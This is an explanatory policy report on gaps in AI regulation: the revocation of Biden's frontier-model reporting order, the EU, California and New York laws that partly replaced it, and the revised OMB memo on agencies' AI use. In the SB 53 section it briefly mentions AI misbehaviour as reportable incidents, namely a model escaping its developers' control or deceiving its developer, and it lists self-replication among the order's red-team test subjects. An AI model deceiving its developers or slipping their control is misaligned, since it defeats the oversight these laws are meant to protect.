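# Regulatory gaps created when AI rules are withdrawn before replacements arrive

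## How rules end, and what counts as a gap

A regulatory gap is the time between a rule ceasing to have effect and its replacement taking effect. A gap can be accidental, as when a law expires while the legislature is busy with something else, or deliberate, as when a new government removes a rule it dislikes before deciding what should replace it. In the United States, deliberate gaps cluster around changes of president. Every president from Reagan to Biden who took over from the other party froze the predecessor's unfinished regulations within days of taking office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). Donald Trump did so again on 20 January 2025.

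Rules on artificial intelligence are vulnerable to such gaps because they are new. Governments in the United States and the European Union wrote most of them after 2020, often as orders, memos or guidance that a successor can withdraw in a day, or as laws whose main duties would not take effect for a year or more. Whether withdrawing a rule leaves a gap, and how long the gap lasts, depends on the rule's legal form and on whether anyone had to obey it yet.

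### The instruments and how each one ends

A statute is a law passed by the legislature, which in the US means Congress, with the president's signature or over the president's veto. Only another statute can repeal it, though a court can strike it down as unconstitutional. Some statutes have a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless Congress renews them. Repeal is slow and public, but a statute can expire without any action by Congress, which can leave a gap that nobody voted for.

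Most statutes leave the details to a federal agency, which supplies them by regulation. A valid regulation binds the public just as a statute does. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments. It then publishes the final rule with its reasons and answers to the significant comments. Under the U.S. Code, the rule normally cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication. The Act's definition of rulemaking includes repeal, so an agency must normally repeat these steps to repeal a regulation and explain why it has changed its mind, as *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) describes.

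Repealing a rule can take months. Comment periods generally run from 30 to 60 days, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). The White House also reviews the proposed and final text of significant regulations, generally within 90 days each, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program. With two 90-day reviews, a 60-day comment period and the 30-day wait before the repeal takes effect, the process would take 270 days, not counting time spent drafting the repeal or reading the comments.

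An agency can skip the comment stage if it finds "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then usually issues an interim final rule, which can take effect immediately, and takes comments afterwards. Despite its name, an interim final rule has no end date and stays in force until the agency changes or repeals it. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum, a think tank, which found that agencies had never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules they had published since the early 1990s.

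Agencies have long taken shortcuts of this kind. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, counted 1,177 major rules, those with the largest economic effects, published between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 116 were interim final rules with no prior proposal, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted all final rules, large and small, from 20 January to 31 July 2025 and found that about 31% skipped notice and comment. The two counts cover different sets of rules, so they don't by themselves show how much the practice has grown. But Hart-Curran and Kranz describe new uses of the Act's other exemptions. In December 2025 the Justice Department relied on the exemption for grants to repeal, without a comment period, the parts of its civil rights regulations that barred recipients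 of federal money from practices with a discriminatory effect. They point out that many such actions are binding immediately, so they can have effects before a court reviews them.

Congress can also cancel rules quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. An agency must send each new rule to both houses and to GAO before the rule can take effect, and a major rule must normally wait 60 days. Congress can then cancel the rule by a joint resolution, which needs only simple majorities and the president's signature, or a veto override. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution if they act in time. If a session ends too soon after a rule arrives, the period for acting on it restarts in the next session, so a new Congress can cancel rules from the last months of the old administration. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank critical of the practice, calculated that cancellation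 took an average of 48 days from start to finish for 15 rules, and 12 days for a rule on internet privacy. The agency may not reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a later law allows it, so it cannot fill the gap with something similar on its own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*, updated in October 2026, lists 43 cancelled rules, 23 of them in the 2025–26 Congress. The Act covers some guidance and policy memos as well as regulations, but not presidential orders.

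The Administrative Procedure Act's 30-day wait before a rule takes effect does not apply to a rule that removes a restriction. Unless a repeal is large enough to count as major, the agency can make it effective on the day of publication, while a replacement that imposes duties must normally wait at least 30 days. An agency that published both on the same day without coordinating their effective dates would unintentionally open a 30-day gap.

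An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has legal force only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power in question, and a later president can generally revoke it (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). It requires no public comment period, and although it must normally be published in the Federal Register, it does not have to wait for publication to take effect. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives an example of repeated reversals. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in January 2009, each within six weeks of taking office. Regulations that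 an agency has adopted to carry out an order are harder to undo because they must be repealed separately.

Memos to agencies are just as easy to replace. The president, the chief of staff or the White House budget office can use one to direct how agencies buy, use or supervise something, and the next holder of the office can issue a different one. The January 2025 freeze was a memo. It directed agencies to issue nothing new until a Trump appointee had approved it, to pull back rules awaiting publication, and to consider postponing others, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Regulatory Reform in the Trump Administration*. The memo, printed in the Federal Register as *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025), covers guidance as well as regulations.

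Guidance is an agency's explanation of how it reads or applies the law. It creates no new legal duty for the public, and unless a specific statute requires more, the agency can withdraw it without notice or comment. The underlying law stays in force, so a company that relied on the guidance has the same obligations as before. But the company no longer has the agency's account of how to comply, which may matter a lot in practice.

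A European Union regulation is closer to a US statute than to a US regulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, must both agree to it. Amendments follow the same procedure. The Commission cannot suspend a regulation on its own authority, though the regulation may give it power to settle technical details. An amendment enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. Until then the original text remains law, including its start dates, so legislators who want to postpone a duty have to finish the amendment before the duty begins.

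### Kinds of gap

A legal gap exists when no binding rule covers a matter. Identifying one takes some checking, because a state law or an older federal statute may still apply in part. A repeal doesn't always create a gap. Bowers and Sheffner describe how, in October 2019, two federal agencies repealed a 2015 definition of the waters that the Clean Water Act protects and restored the earlier regulations in the same document. The agencies adopted a new definition in April 2020. Landowners had a definition throughout, even though it kept changing.

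An enforcement gap is a period in which a rule remains law but the authority has said it will not enforce it, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule on exports of AI chips. Congress can create a similar gap by barring an agency from spending money on enforcement. The rule then stays in effect, but the Congressional Research Service describes its practical status as "less clear". Unlike after a repeal, violating the rule is still unlawful and a later administration may decide to enforce it, so a cautious firm may well keep complying.

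Postponement delays duties that lawmakers have enacted but that do not yet apply. Courts generally treat a US agency's delay of a published regulation as an amendment, which requires the full rulemaking procedure, but agencies often make short delays without it. In January 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency delayed 30 rules by 60 days without first taking public comments, on the ground that the rules were about to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking*.

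A replacement rule can take effect as soon as the old one ends and still leave a gap if it covers fewer companies or activities. Counting the days between rules would miss this gap, so it makes sense to report which companies or activities are no longer covered. Voluntary guidance issued in place of a binding rule does not close a gap, since nobody has to follow it.

### Measuring a gap

The gap runs from the date the old rule stopped binding, or the date the authority stopped enforcing it if that was earlier, to the date a successor became binding. It is also worth recording the date by which the authority promised a successor, if it promised one, and the date it began enforcing the successor. A US regulation can have an effective date, when it formally becomes law, and a later compliance date, when people must start doing what it requires. The compliance date is usually the one to use for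 studying conduct.

To see how the dates combine, suppose an agency requires 40 companies that run automated warehouses to report serious accidents and receives 200 reports a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | The agency stops enforcing the rule and promises a replacement within 90 days |
| 30 May 2025 | The promised date passes |
| 1 September 2025 | Repeal takes effect |
| 1 March 2026 | A replacement becomes binding on 15 of the 40 companies |
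| 1 June 2026 | The agency begins to enforce the replacement |

The enforcement gap lasts 184 days and the legal gap that follows lasts 181, for a total regulatory gap of 365 days. The agency took 275 days longer than it had promised. No company faced a penalty for 457 days, which includes the three months when the new rule was binding but the agency had not begun to enforce it. These figures apply only to the 15 companies under the new rule; for the other 25, the gap has no end. An official could truthfully call this a six-month gap and a critic could call it a fifteen-month one, so any figure needs its start and end dates.

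### The baseline

In a variation on this example, the agency published the accident rule in 2024 but set the compliance date at 1 January 2026, so no company had filed a report when the agency announced its change of position in March 2025. The other dates are the same. The gap relative to the planned rule is 59 days, from 1 January to 1 March 2026, but there is no gap relative to earlier practice because the companies reported nothing before or after the repeal.

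The evidence also differs between the two cases. In the original case, the agency can count the reports it lost. If only 20 came in voluntarily during the year without enforcement, 180 are missing. In the altered case there is no count, and the best available figure is a forecast of about 32 reports, based on 59 days at 200 a year. That forecast can be no more accurate than the agency's guess of 200.

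Rules fairly often end before they take effect. Bowers and Sheffner cite an interim final rule that the Department of Agriculture issued in December 2016, interpreting the Packers and Stockyards Act, a law on the livestock trade. The department delayed the rule twice and repealed it in October 2017, leaving its regulations without the paragraph that the rule would have added. TRG (2017), a consultancy's memo on regulatory freezes, covers ten published rules that agencies delayed and then withdrew around changes of administration, before the rules took effect. Agencies replaced six of them immediately, followed a seventh with new rulemaking several months later, and did no new rulemaking for the other three.

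Several AI rules, including the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, were withdrawn or postponed before they applied. A critic of the EU postponement can fairly claim that people will go without a protection that lawmakers had promised from a certain date, but not that harm rose because the protection stopped, since it had never started. However, companies prepare for a rule before it applies by hiring compliance staff, commissioning tests and rewriting contracts, and some of them will stop when the date moves. This change in practice can be large, but it has no official date and few companies publish figures on it.

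A planned rule is also an uncertain baseline, because even if the government had left it alone, a court might have blocked it, the agency might have enforced it late, or companies might have ignored it for a year or two. A gap measured against a planned rule is therefore better read as an upper limit on the loss than as an estimate.

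## Reporting duties for developers of the largest AI models

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on artificial intelligence. Most of it instructed federal agencies about their own work, but Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and as of December 2026 no binding federal duty has taken its place.

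### What developers had to report

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal power over private companies. This 1950 law gives the president powers to prepare American industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when needed to administer the Act, including to study whether US industry can support national defence. Earlier presidents had delegated this power to Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to survey industries. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

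The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a model with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses that could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), these companies had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis":

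- current and planned training of such models, and the physical and digital security around the training;
- who owns and holds the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output), and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and the safety measures the company took.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had not yet written guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests of their own related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

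Owners of large computing clusters, whether or not they trained models, also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Biden left the technical thresholds to the Commerce Department and set interim ones. A model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A cluster was covered if it sat in a single data centre, had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 11.6 days, although no real training run sustains the theoretical maximum.

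The order also directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Commerce proposed the regulations in January 2024 but had not finalized them when Trump took office.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duty on developers. On 26 January the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop covered models. The White House announced in a fact sheet that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote later that year that Commerce had collected initial responses from major developers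 and computing providers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the survey as a pilot. Little else about it is public. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing the answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence, so nobody outside the government can say how many companies replied, how complete their answers were, or whether any official acted on them.

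The Bureau's proposed rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have required the regular reports. Each quarter, a company would have to email the Bureau if it was training a model above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The Bureau would then send questions on the order's three subjects, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company that had reported once and then had nothing new to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters.

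The proposal differed from the order in some respects. It added a fourth subject, covering any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. It raised the networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

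The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that complying with the rule would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 had to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's working time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was open for comment until 11 October 2024, 101 days before the inauguration. Commerce never issued a final rule, and in February 2026 a tracker of Federal Register documents still listed it as a proposal. A proposed rule is not binding, so the "ongoing" reporting duty in Biden's order had in practice consisted of one survey.

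### The revocation, step by step

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memos, including Order 14110. The revocation immediately ended that order's instructions to the Commerce Department to require reports and to write rules for cloud companies. It also ended the interim computing thresholds, which had not appeared in any final regulation.

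The revocation ended the instruction to survey companies but left the underlying statutes unchanged. Commerce kept its power to conduct such surveys under the Defense Production Act, and the answers it already held remained confidential. In a notice to Congress, printed with the order in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which had supported the cloud provisions, remained in effect.

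Trump directed two White House advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions. They had 45 days, until 6 March, to list more orders to revoke and orders to replace them. These instructions were the closest thing to a promise of a replacement, but they did not mention AI.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which dealt only with AI. It required officials to identify any action taken under Biden's order that might obstruct "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on agencies'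 use and purchase of AI. An action plan was due within 180 days, by 22 July 2025.

Neither of the January 2025 orders committed the government to a new reporting duty. The White House published its action plan on 23 July, a day after the deadline. The plan recommended that the government work with developers to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, so these evaluations would again depend on the developers' agreement.

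Several products of Biden's executive order outlasted it. NIST's guide to managing the risks of generative AI, published in July 2024, remained available, though it had always been voluntary. NIST also kept its AI Safety Institute, which Commerce renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The government's framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA also survived, though it soon came under revision.

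A gap in federal reporting law for AI developers opened on 20 January 2025. The government lost the prospect of a second survey compared with earlier practice, and a stream of reports compared with the proposed rule. If the rule had been in force by spring 2025, seven quarterly deadlines would have passed by December 2026, from 15 April 2025 to 15 October 2026. With the Bureau's maximum of 15 companies, that would have meant at most 105 notices, although the Bureau expected the number of covered companies to grow.

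### What filled the gap, and when

The earliest substitutes were voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed with NIST in August 2024, giving the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. They survived the revocation because they did not depend on the reporting duty. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they left out some leading developers and did not provide for publishing test results.

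The next binding duties came from the European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024 that applies to any company placing a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including American ones. Its duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, 194 days after the revocation. A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

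The Commission could not enforce these duties or issue fines for breaches until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice, but Meta declined. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each covered model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, 346 days after the revocation. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as Biden's order. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These include a loss of control over a model that causes injury, and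 a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these developers. Smaller developers above the threshold must report incidents too, but the penalty does not apply to them.

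SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or standard that is at least as strict on incident reporting. A developer can then comply with California's duty by following the federal one. So far there is no federal reporting rule to designate.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to match California's law more closely. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, 711 days after the revocation. Until then it adds nothing to what developers must do, though some may be preparing for it. Once it takes effect, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

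| Duty | Who reports | To whom | What | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data; owners of large clusters | Commerce Department | Training plans, weights and their security, red-team results; cluster location and power | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Survey January 2024; ended 20 January 2025 |
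| Agreements with NIST | Anthropic and OpenAI | AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Access to major new models | None | August 2024; voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Notice of covered models, serious incidents; technical documentation on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Binding August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
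| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Office of Emergency Services; some documents to the public | Incidents, summaries of risks from internal use, safety frameworks, model reports | $1 million per violation | Binding and enforceable January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Department of Financial Services; some documents to the public | Incidents, safety frameworks | $1 million, then $3 million | Binding January 2027 |

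The substitutes replace some of the lost information much better than the rest. They cover red-team results best, because California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the EU can demand the details. Only the EU requires advance notice of training, and only for models that will cross the threshold, rather than for all planned training. No substitute requires a report on who holds a model's weights, although California requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover how they secure unreleased weights. Neither the EU nor the state laws require the owner of a large cluster to report its location and power. None of these laws covers foreign customers who train models on US cloud services.

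Unlike Biden's order, the new laws require companies to report incidents. In a comment on the 2024 proposal, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked Commerce to require companies to report unforeseen behaviour by their systems within a week of discovering it. California and New York adopted similar duties, but only for serious cases.

The recipient has also changed, from Commerce to a state emergency office. Commerce could combine a company's answers with intelligence about foreign weapons programmes or hacking groups, which the state office does not normally have. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require it. How useful the reports are depends a good deal on what the state does with them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues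 that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### What the federal government can require in December 2026

No federal statute or regulation specifically requires AI developers to report on their models, safety tests or computing clusters. Rules that cover companies in general still apply to them. Listed companies, for example, must disclose material cyber incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

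The Trump administration has made requests of developers instead of imposing a duty to report. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which revived some tasks from Biden's order, with a focus on cybersecurity. It asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this disclosure as voluntary, as does the Congressional Research Service, which warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

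The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Because the benchmarks for deciding this are classified, Tech Policy Press has proposed a public test based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers would at least know whether they were under review.

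In late September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In October, a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

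The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which gives this view some support. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* urges Congress to define each agency's role by statute, with CAISI leading on evaluation.

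A developer that fears a forced suspension may well tell the government more than Biden's survey asked for, so the practical gap could be smaller than the legal one, at least for companies that work closely with the White House. But these companies have no published rule to read or challenge in court, and the administration can change what it expects from one month to the next. A company outside these arrangements has no duty to report to the government.

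Congress has considered binding replacements but has not passed one. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills would require incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

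Three newer or revised proposals would go further than the 2024 rule. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the federal gap would last well into 2028.

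### How much the old duty was worth

Some critics considered the duty too weak for its loss to matter. It produced one round of answers, in which a handful of companies described their own tests. It gave Commerce no power to delay a model or demand a fix. The Bureau acknowledged in 2024 that the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and a $10,000 fine would have little effect on a company that spends billions on computing.

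Biden's officials set the threshold for the next generation of models, which arrived quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, had exceeded it. Companies reported on themselves, but section 705 also allows the government to inspect their records and premises and to take sworn testimony. Commerce could therefore check an answer it doubted, although the proposed rule contained no plan for inspections. The lack of any published result is harder to defend. Supporters can show that the survey gave officials information about unreleased models, but they cannot point to a decision that it changed.

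Other critics thought the duty exceeded the president's legal authority. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era defence statute, for an order driven by concerns about broader harms to society, such as discrimination and job losses. On this view, Congress gave the president the act to secure supplies for national defence, and a permanent system for overseeing AI safety needs its own statute.

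Commerce defended the duty on narrower grounds in the proposed rule, arguing that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on AI models. The government therefore had to know which models exist, whether they are reliable and whether an adversary could steal or disable them. Commerce added that the government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who use such models. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and section 705 expressly permits studies of industrial capability. The law firm Skadden (2024) likewise treated the Bureau's power to survey industry as established.

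The 2024 survey looks fairly safe on this reasoning, because it resembled the one-off studies the Bureau has long carried out. Quarterly reports with no end date are harder to describe as a study, and the fourth subject, a model's general safety and reliability, was also less clearly linked to defence. The Supreme Court had also ruled in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, that judges should decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. No court ruled on the reporting duty, so it is unclear whether a challenge would have succeeded.

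The two criticisms weaken each other to some extent. A duty only to answer questions was easier to defend in court because it gave Commerce no control over the models. The stronger duty that some critics wanted would have needed a new statute.

The existing reporting duty also depended on Congress, which had extended most of the Defense Production Act, including section 705, only to 30 September 2025. Even if Trump had left Biden's order in place and Commerce had finished its rule, the duty would have lapsed after that date unless Congress renewed the Act.

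## Memos and guidance on AI in federal agencies, hiring and lending

Many documents on AI that federal agencies wrote under Biden stayed in place when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but his officials withdrew several in 2025. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew its memo on agencies' own use of AI and replaced it in the same document. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, took down its advice on AI in hiring without replacing it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders, withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice.

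### The March 2024 memo

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, set binding rules for almost every federal agency. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow its safeguards, and the memo did not cover AI in national security systems. It created no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an agency's breach had to rely on other laws.

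The safeguards applied to AI whose output was "a principal basis" for a decision affecting people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. While using it, the agency had to monitor it, train its operators and decide which actions needed human approval.

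Agencies had further duties when a system affected people's rights, for example by flagging a benefit claim as fraudulent. They had to check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, consult the people affected, notify anyone who received an adverse decision, and offer human review. Where practicable, people could also opt out and deal with a human instead.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. OMB could extend the deadline once for a particular use, by up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

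According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies had identified 227 AI uses affecting rights or safety by 16 December 2024, and 206 of them (91%) had extensions. The other 21 had to comply on time. Missing a single practice was enough to require an extension, so having one did not mean that an agency had done nothing. But agencies most often asked for more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work on emerging risks, which are the core of the scheme.

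### One memo replaces another

The revocation of Biden's order left M-24-10 in place, "at least for now", as the online law and policy journal Just Security noted soon afterwards. OMB had issued the memo partly under the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required one, so withdrawing it without a successor would have left that duty unmet. Executive Order 14179 required a revision by 24 March 2025. The new version, M-25-21, came out on 3 April, ten days late and 73 days after the revocation.

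OMB's 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, "rescinds and replaces" the old one. Agencies were always bound by one memo or the other, so there was no legal gap.

The deadline did lapse, however. Agencies got 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document the new minimum practices, and they had no deadline before 3 April 2026 to stop using a system that fell short. For the 21 uses without an extension, a requirement that had applied for 123 days was lifted for a year. The extensions on the other 206 would have run out by 1 December 2025 at the latest, so the new memo gave agencies at least 123 more days for those uses. The safeguards became due 488 days after the original deadline of December 2024.

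The replacement also asks for less in some respects:

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered uses | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, extendable by up to a year | 3 April 2026, no extensions |
| Testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training | Required | Required |
| Human review or appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
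| Telling people about an adverse decision made with AI | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable for rights-impacting AI | Not required, except in pilots where possible |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate test; assessments must cover plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |
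| Pilots with real users | Covered | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deciding that a presumed use is not covered | Chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |

The loss of notice matters most to the public, because people who do not know that software contributed to a refusal have little reason to use the appeal the new memo still offers. But Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the new memo also kept the chief AI officers, agency governance boards and published inventories from the old one.

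### What agencies had done by April 2026

A federal statute requires agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, so this duty did not depend on either memo. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the administration moved publication of the 2025 inventory from 2 December to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown.

Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses in the consolidated inventory, or 12%, as high-impact. FedScoop, a news outlet covering government technology, compares this with about 16% in the two older categories for 2024. The fall looks smaller against the December 2024 figures. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the first tally for 2024 at 1,757 uses, and the 227 covered uses are 13% of that. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*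 (2026) reports that agencies later raised the 2024 total to 2,133. That revision is also why some accounts put growth in 2025 at 105% and others at about 70%.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done when the deadline passed. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has most of the government's high-impact AI uses, filled in all nine safeguard fields for the 90 it had deployed. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which took them outside the requirement. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review. The State Department retired one use and had no information on appeals for the other two.

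The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had neither posted an update nor replied to FedScoop. The Federation of American Scientists warned that smaller agencies with fewer resources might struggle to build safeguards. Lack of resources is a weaker excuse for these large departments, which had known about most of the practices since March 2024.

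Homeland Security posted its update, which lists more than 50 high-impact uses, in July, about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had retired three of these uses since January. One was "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to estimate whether a person awaiting an immigration decision would abscond. ICE also relabelled a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although the tool had been operating since September 2025, and removed the entries on the tool's safeguards.

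Together, Veterans Affairs, State and Homeland Security retired or set back nine high-impact uses. The true total is probably higher, since NASA and Labor gave no numbers. The inventories rarely include the reason for a retirement, so it is hard to tell how many of these uses ended because of the deadline.

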